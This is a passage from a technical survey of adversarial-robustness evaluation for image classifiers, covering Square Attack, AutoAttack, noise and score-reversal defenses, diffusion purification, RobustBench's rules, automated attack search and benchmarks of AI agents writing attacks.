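Square Attack lowered the single network's accuracy by more than 51 points after the gradient attacks had lowered it by fewer than three, but it lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 1.6 points. The paper doesn't mention averaging repeated queries in Square Attack, so a version that did might have lowered accuracy further.

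The transfer attack revealed how weak the ensemble was. The researchers ran APGD on the classifiers without their front ends, then tested the attacked images on the full model. This works because the front end hardly changes an image, so an image that fools the classifier usually fools the full model too. BPDA works for the same reason when it ignores the front end in the backward pass.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that randomness alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack. The researchers built an ensemble from three architectures without front ends, each adversarially trained at 2/255. PGD without averaging reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 64%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 29%, close to the members' average of 30% when PGD attacked each one separately.

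### Adding noise to every query

Some researchers use noise deliberately to protect models that outsiders can only query. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add Gaussian noise to each image before the network classifies it. They prove that the noise reverses the outcome of a comparison with a probability of at most

2 L ν √d / |h|

where ν is the size of the noise, d the number of colour values, h the true change in the loss, and L a limit on how fast the loss can change with the image. Qin and colleagues conclude that more noise relative to the attacker's step gives better protection. But this is an upper bound, so it can't guarantee that the attack goes wrong often, as Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, also point out. It is often empty as well. For CIFAR-10 with ν = 0.02 and a perturbation limit of 0.05, the bound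 is above 100% for every square up to 12 pixels wide.

Their experiments are more informative. The table shows the share of images on which Square Attack did not succeed within 10,000 queries, for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05. For each defense, Qin and colleagues tuned the square size and chose the best of 1, 5 or 10 repeated queries per comparison.

| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Square Attack failed |
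|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 2.0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.60% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuning on noisy images, noise of 0.05 | 92.40% | 37.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 49.9% |
| Adversarial training, noise of 0.05 | 87.40% | 73.0% |

Noise alone gave little protection once the attacker adapted by averaging repeated readings. In another CIFAR-10 test, with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 30.1% of images without averaging, 16.2% with five readings per comparison and 12.1% with ten. Averaging helped even though taking ten readings left the attack only a tenth as many steps.

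Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that adding a little noise to the input neutralizes most query attacks. Qin and colleagues think this overestimates how well small noise works, because an attacker can respond with larger test changes. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the network's hidden features instead.

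Qin and colleagues' main experiments include no white-box attack. Such an attack would very probably succeed against an ordinary network with noise of 0.02, because the noise barely changes the network and an attacker can average the gradients. Even without gradient averaging, PGD reduced the random ensemble with no front ends to only 2% accuracy.

### Scores that point the wrong way

A defense can also mislead Square Attack without any randomness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, change the scores after the network has classified the image, so that the visible margin rises while the true margin falls. They divide the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverse the direction within each one. In their linear version, with the standard settings, a true margin m becomes

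visible margin = 2c − m

where c is the middle of the interval that contains m.

With τ = 6, the first interval runs from 0 to 6 and its middle is 3. If the true margin is 5, the attacker sees 1. A square that lowers the true margin to 4 raises the visible one to 2, so Square Attack rejects it. A square that raises the true margin to 5.5 lowers the visible one to 0.5, so the attack keeps it and moves away from its goal. It can still succeed if a single square takes the true margin below zero, but it can no longer get there through a series of small improvements. An ordinary user sees the same predicted class, and Chen and colleagues adjust the scores to make the network's stated confidence more accurate.

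Square Attack with 2,500 queries at 8/255 reduced a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 to 0.09% accuracy without the defense and 80.59% with it. An adversarially trained network kept 67.44% accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, the defense raised a WideResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 9.25% to 62.51%.

White-box attacks still succeed. Chen and colleagues say that their method doesn't improve worst-case robustness, and that it would raise a model's AutoAttack score "in an undesirable manner". Someone with the network's weights can read the original scores before the defense changes them and run any attack on those, including Square Attack. The images that reduced the undefended network to 0.09% should also fool the defended one, because the defense almost never changes the predicted class.

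An attacker who sees only the altered scores can also adapt. Chen and colleagues tried a Square Attack that looks for higher margins instead of lower ones. With 100 queries, it reduced accuracy under the linear defense from 81.36% to 57.31%. So they designed a second version of the defense using a sine curve, which both rises and falls, and accuracy stayed at 76.41%.

Fu and colleagues broke much of this protection by alternating. Their attack lowers the visible margin until it stops making progress, then raises it until it gets stuck again, and so on. They also tried two attacks that sometimes accept a worse result, and proposed a defense of their own. Dashed Line Defense cuts each interval into narrow bands, in which the visible margin alternately follows and opposes the true one. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images that a RegNet-Y classified correctly, at ε = 0.05 with 2,500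 queries:

| Defense | Ordinary Square Attack | Alternating version | Lowest of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, linear | 79.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, sine | 61.7% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Random noise of 0.02 | 53.8% | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

The comparison favors random noise because none of the four versions averages repeated queries. It also doesn't cover attackers who have the model's weights. Dashed Line Defense never changes the predicted class, so the images that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 3.1% also fool the defended network. Its 66.3% accuracy may be useful to a company that exposes only its model's scores, but under RobustBench's threat model its accuracy is at most 3.1%.

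### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. A purifier based on one adds random noise to the input image and then removes it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Too little noise leaves the attack intact, but too much can turn the image into one from another class, which *NADD* (2026) calls "purification error".

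The best-known purifier of this kind, DiffPure, had a published robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which adds that later tests found such gains overestimated. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, show how much the result depends on effort. They attacked DiffPure on 1,024 images at 8/255:

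| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, one gradient per step | 69.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, average of 10 gradients | 55.96% |
| PGD, 200 steps, average of 20 gradients | 48.93% |

The weakest attack nearly reproduces the published figure, and the strongest removes another 20 points. Nothing suggests that accuracy would stop falling there.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the purifier removes adversarial changes or just makes the right attack hard to find, by telling the attacker in advance which random numbers a simpler purifier would use. Accuracy was 47.27% without this knowledge, 45.41% when the attacker knew the noise added at the start, 35.25% when it knew the noise used during the removal steps, and 16.80% when it knew both. Most of the protection therefore came from unpredictability. A real attacker can't normally know the random numbers, so 16.80% isn't the purifier's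 robust accuracy in the usual sense. Liu and colleagues argue that the randomness gives some genuine protection, since one perturbation has to work for many different draws.

BPDA is less effective against diffusion purifiers than against the denoising front end. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that simple filters and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so an attacker can ignore them in the backward pass. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean images substantially, so the approximation fails. Another attack, DiffBreak, makes smooth, large-scale changes that the purifier doesn't remove. In tests by *TARO* (2026), it reduced the robust accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0%. But DiffBreak limits how different the image looks, not how much each colour value changes, so this result doesn't replace the figures at 8/255.

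Thorough tests also take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues' strongest attack took about seven days on eight graphics processors for 1,024 ImageNet images. Square Attack would take even more. If a purifier takes 100 denoising steps per image, 5,000 iterations with 20 readings each would require ten million denoising passes for one image.

Random outputs also make successes harder to count. *Keep It Real* notes that a diffusion-based defense sometimes misclassifies an image that it usually gets right. AutoAttack never attacks an image that the model gets wrong at the start. Suppose a model classifies an unaltered image correctly nine times out of ten but gets it wrong on that first pass. AutoAttack counts the image as a failure for the defense without attacking it. If someone later retests the saved images, the same image will probably count as a success for the defense, even though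 it was never attacked. Attacking every image and averaging the results over several runs fixes this problem.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) did this for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The first version of their report, titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, had a coding error that allowed oversized perturbations. The figures below come from the corrected version.

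The defense feeds the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It also combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the predictions so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each class. Each class's final score therefore comes from one layer, and a small change to the image can change which layer that is.

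Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 images from each dataset at 8/255 and averaged ten runs. Each of the four PGD rows adds something to the one before:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
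| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax while generating the adversarial images lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points, more than any other change to the attack. Averaging gradients lowered it by only another 5 points at first, though Zhang and colleagues later averaged up to 100 gradients per step. The defense retains a little robustness, but AutoAttack overestimated it by about 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100.

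The original evaluation had seemed unusually convincing because attacks on the model produced recognizable features of the target class, as they often do on robust networks. This suggested that the gradients were useful, but two existing checks would have indicated otherwise. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random numbers. They also modified the model so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack code found one for only 60% of the images.

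### How well RobustBench's rules hold up

RobustBench's ban on random outputs would have excluded the randomized front-end ensemble, DiffPure and the multi-resolution defense, all of which had misleadingly high AutoAttack scores. Without the ban, the front-end ensemble's 90.8% would be about 17 points above the current CIFAR-10 leader's score.

The ban also excludes random models that AutoAttack can test properly, such as the ensemble of three architectures. This is a real drawback, but distinguishing these models from the ones AutoAttack can't test properly requires an adaptive attack. Adding Square Attack to the rand version wouldn't solve the problem, since the front-end ensemble got its score from that combination. The case for the ban is therefore strong as long as the leaderboard relies on an automatic test.

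The rules are less effective against deterministic models. A single network with the denoising front end would qualify, because it gives repeatable outputs, has non-zero gradients and runs no optimization loop. Its score would be 41.0%, although the true value is at most 15.2%. RobustBench would still flag it with a warning, because Square Attack removed far more than 0.2 points.

Score-altering defenses could also escape the warning. Chen and colleagues' published method optimizes the scores in a loop for each image, which the rules forbid, but the same reversal can be written as a simple formula without a loop. That formula and Dashed Line Defense, which also needs no loop, both seem to meet all three conditions. Both mislead Square Attack and reverse the gradient of the margin in some places. A developer could also generate a defense's noise from the image itself, so that the same image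 always gives the same output but similar images get unpredictably different scores. For defenses that only alter scores, the organizers could close this gap with little effort by running AutoAttack on the network without the added step and testing the resulting images on the full model.

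## Alternatives to a fixed set of attacks

AutoAttack runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model, so it works poorly on defenses that require different attacks or settings. Some researchers instead search automatically for an attack that suits the model, and AI agents now write the attack themselves. Others have developed standard attacks that are stronger or need less compute, or tests that check whether an evaluation could have found adversarial examples.

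### Searching for an attack that suits the model

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) noticed that existing adaptive attacks share many reusable parts, and they built Adaptive AutoAttack to search for good combinations of them. Tramèr and colleagues held that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and Yao, Bielik and colleagues agree that inventing a new kind of attack takes an expert.

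The parts are eight attacks (including all of AutoAttack's), five loss functions with several variants, and changes to the network that make its gradients more useful. The tool can remove a layer or apply BPDA to it. It attacks the changed network, but an image counts as a success only if it also fools the original. The search works as follows:

1. Try the possible network changes with a simple APGD attack, and keep the best.
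2. Run 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, using the results so far to choose the next candidate's settings.
3. Test the best 16 candidates on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, and keep the winner.
4. Set aside the images that the winner breaks, and repeat from step 2 until there are three attacks.

Yao and colleagues tested 24 CIFAR-10 defenses. On ten of them, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, measured in percentage points of robust accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for some of the defenses:

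| Defense | AutoAttack | Search | Attacks selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues, which rejects doubtful images | 77.64 | 39.54 | Square Attack twice, then APGD |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained, 4/255 | 64.91 | 63.56 | APGD three times |
| The same, with 30 times the time limit | 64.91 | 17.70 | NES |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 | Square Attack three times |
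| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training, 4/255 | 19.82 | 11.11 | APGD three times |
| JPEG compression and a layer that alters the scores | 15.27 | 5.24 | APGD twice, then FGSM |

The two largest gains are less impressive than they look. Yao and colleagues got the 50.8-point gain against the defense by Stutz and colleagues by letting the tool combine eight attacks instead of the usual three. This reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 26.87%. But Stutz and colleagues had already reduced it to 31.6% with an attack designed for their defense, so the search improved on the best earlier result by less than 5 points. With three attacks, the search did worse than their attack.

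The second-largest gain, 47.2 points, is for a k-winners-take-all network, a defense that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken by hand. The evaluation took 64 hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than three for AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues made three of the ten models themselves by adding older defenses to existing networks.

Still, the k-winners-take-all result is a serious failure for AutoAttack. The standard version overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 47 percentage points, even though it includes Square Attack.

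### When the search selects Square Attack

Yao and colleagues list the attacks that the tool selected for each model. The tool chose gradient-free attacks for only two kinds of defense, k-winners-take-all and the one by Stutz and colleagues. For nearly all the others, it relied mainly on gradient attacks such as APGD, usually with a loss other than cross-entropy.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimates a gradient from the network's outputs at random points around the image. Yao and colleagues believed NES had already broken k-winners-take-all. For the test at 8/255, they removed it from the search to see whether the tool could find another way to break the defense. The tool selected Square Attack for all three places, each time with a different loss.

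At 4/255, with a limit of one second per image, the tool selected only APGD and barely improved on AutoAttack. This may be because the tool discards any attack that exceeds the limit, and black-box attacks need many queries. With 30 seconds, it selected NES and robust accuracy fell from 63.56% to 17.70%. An automatic search can therefore wrongly favor gradient-based attacks by giving black-box attacks too little time, a familiar mistake in manual evaluations.

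The search also found a way around the reverse sigmoid, a layer in the last row of the table that changes the network's scores to hide its gradients. Removing this layer accounted for most of the 10-point gain.

On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the search changed the result by at most 0.08 points, and on one it did slightly worse than AutoAttack. The attacks it found ran 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack, but finding them took longer than running them. Including the search, the five evaluations took 4,735 minutes, compared with 3,437 for AutoAttack. A developer who tests many versions of one model might make up for the search time by reusing the attack.

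### Building one better ensemble

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2023) introduces AutoAE, which searches for an ensemble once and then uses it on every model. The search starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that breaks the most new images per step. Suppose one attack breaks 300 images in 30 steps and another breaks 400 in 200. AutoAE adds the first, because it breaks ten images per step rather than two, and then counts only the images the second breaks that the first did not.

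Liu, Peng and Tang prove that this method reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible success rate for the same number of steps. The guarantee covers only the candidate attacks, the network and the images used to build the ensemble.

The candidates did not include Square Attack or any other gradient-free attack. For the L-infinity limit, AutoAE built its ensemble on one older CIFAR-10 network and arrived at this list:

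- APGD with cross-entropy, 32 steps
- FAB, 63 steps
- APGD with DLR, 160 steps
- MultiTargeted, 378 steps

That is 633 steps in total, compared with the 9,700 passes AutoAttack needs for an image that survives. Liu, Peng and Tang ran this ensemble and a similar one for L2 on 45 leading RobustBench models and improved on the best known result for 29. Most of the improvements are tiny, with a median of 0.04 points and only seven above 0.1. The largest is 3.28 points, for an L2 network by Rice, Wong and Kolter, followed by 1.44 and 0.60 points, both on ImageNet.

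RobustBench doesn't seem to have recorded all these results. It still lists 66.56% as the best known accuracy for the network at the top of its CIFAR-10 table, although AutoAE reduced that accuracy to 66.53%. "Best known" therefore means the lowest accuracy the organizers have entered, and a lower published one may exist.

Liu, Peng and Tang built another ensemble specifically for that top network, using the same candidate attacks, and report that it reduced the network's accuracy to 46.3%, about 20 points lower than the general ensemble did. A real drop of that size would cast doubt on the whole leaderboard, but a mistake in the experiment seems more likely, since the same attacks had already found so little on this network.

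### Faster gradient attacks

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool with almost the same name as the one from Yao and colleagues, and both teams abbreviate theirs to A³. Liu, Cheng and colleagues run one gradient attack, a form of PGD with the margin as its loss, and improve how it uses its steps rather than searching for a new attack.

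The first improvement is to the starting points. Before each run, the attack gives every class a random weight and moves the image so that the weighted sum of the logits rises. After the first run, it checks which weights led to successes on this model and favors similar ones in later runs. The second improvement is to rank the remaining images by loss at each restart and drop those furthest from being misclassified. The attack starts by dropping none and eventually drops 97%, which leaves more steps for the rest.

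The attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 models, by about 0.1 points on average. It needed about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. Much of the saving in forward passes comes from leaving out Square Attack. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack took 51.2 million forward passes. Roughly 33 million of those came from Square Attack, which made 5,000 queries on each of the approximately 6,590 images that survived. Without those passes, AutoAttack would need about four times as many forward passes as the new attack on this network, instead of 11 times as many.

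Square Attack finds almost nothing on such networks, so the saving is real. But the 47 models don't include k-winners-take-all, and the results provide little evidence about defenses with discontinuous outputs. On Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, where the logits curve sharply, the attack needed only about 2.7 times fewer forward passes than AutoAttack.

MALT, from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* by Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), changes how a targeted attack chooses its target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. MALT ranks each wrong class by its score gap to the right class divided by the size of that gap's gradient, which estimates how far the image has to move. If one class is 2 points behind with a gradient of size 50, and another is 3 points behind with a gradient of size 120, the estimated distances are 0.040 and 0.025,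 so MALT ranks the second class first even though its score is lower. This is close to FAB's estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, but MALT uses it only to choose targets and then runs targeted APGD.

Melamed and colleagues report that MALT is five times faster than AutoAttack on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models and breaks every image that AutoAttack breaks, plus a very small number of others. The choice of targets can't matter on CIFAR-10, where nine targets cover every wrong class. Because MALT uses the gradient both to choose the targets and to reach them, a defense that corrupts the gradient can disrupt both steps.

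### Ranking the attacks themselves

Each new attack comes with tests in which it beats older ones, but these tests often use different numbers of steps or other settings. *AttackBench* by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) compares gradient attacks under the same conditions. It limits every attack to the same number of forward and backward passes and records the smallest successful change it finds for each image. It then ranks the attacks by how close these changes come to the smallest that any tested attack found.

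In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Only a few consistently did well, and coding problems kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all. An attack's strength therefore depends on its implementation as well as its method. The benchmark covers only gradient attacks, so it doesn't rank Square Attack.

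*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses similar measurements to rank 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defenses. It builds an ensemble for a given query budget and estimates how much an attacker has to change each image to fool each model. It then defines an ideal model that is as hard to fool on each image as the best real model for that image, and scores each defense by how close it comes to this ideal.

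This method compares models over a range of perturbation sizes, while RobustBench uses a single limit. But the ideal model depends on which defenses are in the comparison. A new defense that is unusually hard to fool on some images raises the standard for every model, so an old model's score can fall even if nobody has found a better attack on it. A leaderboard would have to freeze the set of reference models or recalculate every score with each new entry.

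### Testing the evaluation

When an attack fails, its record often contains signs of the reason. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues (2022) describe six that a program can check automatically:

- The gradient is missing or zero.
- The loss changes erratically around the image.
- The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image.
- The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
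- The attack fooled a substitute network but not the real one.
- The attack failed even without a limit on the perturbation.

Each indicator comes with a suggested fix, such as more attack steps for the fourth. Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas. They also identified two previously undescribed kinds of failure that affected many popular attack programs and published evaluations.

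*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) proposes a more direct test of the attack. The test slightly modifies the defended network so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the limit, then runs the defense's original evaluation on it. An attack that often fails to find these examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed the test, while stronger attacks that broke those defenses passed. This test exposed the weakness of the original attack on the multi-resolution defense.

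Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the adversarial examples that the test adds may be easier to find than those of the original network. A defense could also pass with one attack and still be broken by another, so the test doesn't produce a score for ranking defenses on a leaderboard.

Some researchers would run quick checks before the slower attacks. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) recommends a fast measure based on the network's internal features and reports a rank correlation with AutoAttack (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81. At 0.81, the measure would order roughly one pair of models in ten differently from AutoAttack, which is acceptable for screening but not for ranking closely matched models.

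### AI agents that write attacks

An AI agent can read a defense's code and write an attack on it, without choosing from a list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works on 75 defenses, of which 51 are working implementations from research projects and 24 are simplified versions from a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy on 1,000 images to less than half of what it is without an attack.

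In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, the best agent on the research code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Carlini and colleagues divided its task into four steps, and the number of defenses fell at each one:

| Step | Defenses out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step gradient attack | 13 |
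| Break it with a multi-step gradient attack | 11 |

Old software was a major obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1. Obfuscated gradients were another obstacle, because the agents never found the right fix when gradients pointed in useless directions. Square Attack would have avoided this second problem, since it needs only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free attacks alone can break many defenses. They count this as a limitation of the benchmark, which is meant to test whether agents can write white-box attacks.

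By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had tested newer agents. The best single model they mention, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research defenses and 79% of the simplified ones. A combination of several agents broke 37% and 87%, respectively. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

The benchmark counts only large failures. An agent that lowered a MeanSparse score by 2 points would get no credit, even though a correction of that size changes the order of the leaderboard. A successful attack also doesn't prove that the published defense fails, because Carlini and colleagues may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

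### What a leaderboard would gain and lose

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so replacing it with a search would make scores harder to compare. The k-winners-take-all network, for example, would score 63.56% or 17.70% depending on the time limit. Yao and colleagues set that limit in seconds, so a faster graphics processor could produce a stronger attack and a lower score. AutoAE avoids this dependence on hardware by limiting the number of steps instead.

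The method is even harder to repeat with AI agents, because two runs may produce different attacks and companies retire old models. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* helps by publishing logs of what the agents did. If the attacker publishes the altered images, though, others can check the result on a deterministic model without repeating the search. Searches and agents are therefore well suited to RobustBench's "best known" column, while AutoAttack continues to supply the standard score.

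Unequal effort would remain a problem in that column, because a model that many people have attacked may rank below a weaker one that nobody has examined. Agents could reduce this imbalance cheaply, since the early ones cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in model fees. But someone still has to get the code running, and Carlini and colleagues could reproduce the defenses from only 46 of 211 papers with public code. RobustBench has an advantage because it already collects working models.

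A faster gradient attack would be the easiest replacement for AutoAttack's first three attacks. If it also replaced Square Attack, RobustBench would lose its 0.2-point warning, which flagged k-winners-take-all. The organizers could avoid most of Square Attack's computation by running it on only 1,000 images, which was enough for Melis and colleagues to expose the weakness of k-winners-take-all. That sample would be too small for the current threshold, however, because 0.2 points would equal only two images.
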